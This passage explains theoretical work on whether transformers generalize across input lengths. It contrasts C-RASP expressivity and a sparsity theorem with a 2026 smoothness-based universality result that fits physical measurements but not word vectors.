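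Ordinary text is the hardest case, because nobody can write down the rule to check whether C-RASP can express it. Golowich and colleagues' sparsity theorem requires less knowledge of the task, but it still assumes that the relevant words are close together or have suitable position labels. In *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) assume smoothness instead of a known rule. They prove that one transformer with fixed parameters can approximate a task at every length if the inputs change gradually and the correct outputs converge as the inputs are sampled more finely.

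In their theory, a longer input means more frequent samples from the same period, not a longer document. For example, a temperature record might have a reading every minute instead of every hour. Their bound on the prediction error also shrinks very slowly as the number of training sequences grows, and it applies only to new inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. When Furuya and colleagues examined real data, physical measurements were smooth enough to fit the assumption over the range they studied, but the vectors representing words in a text were not.
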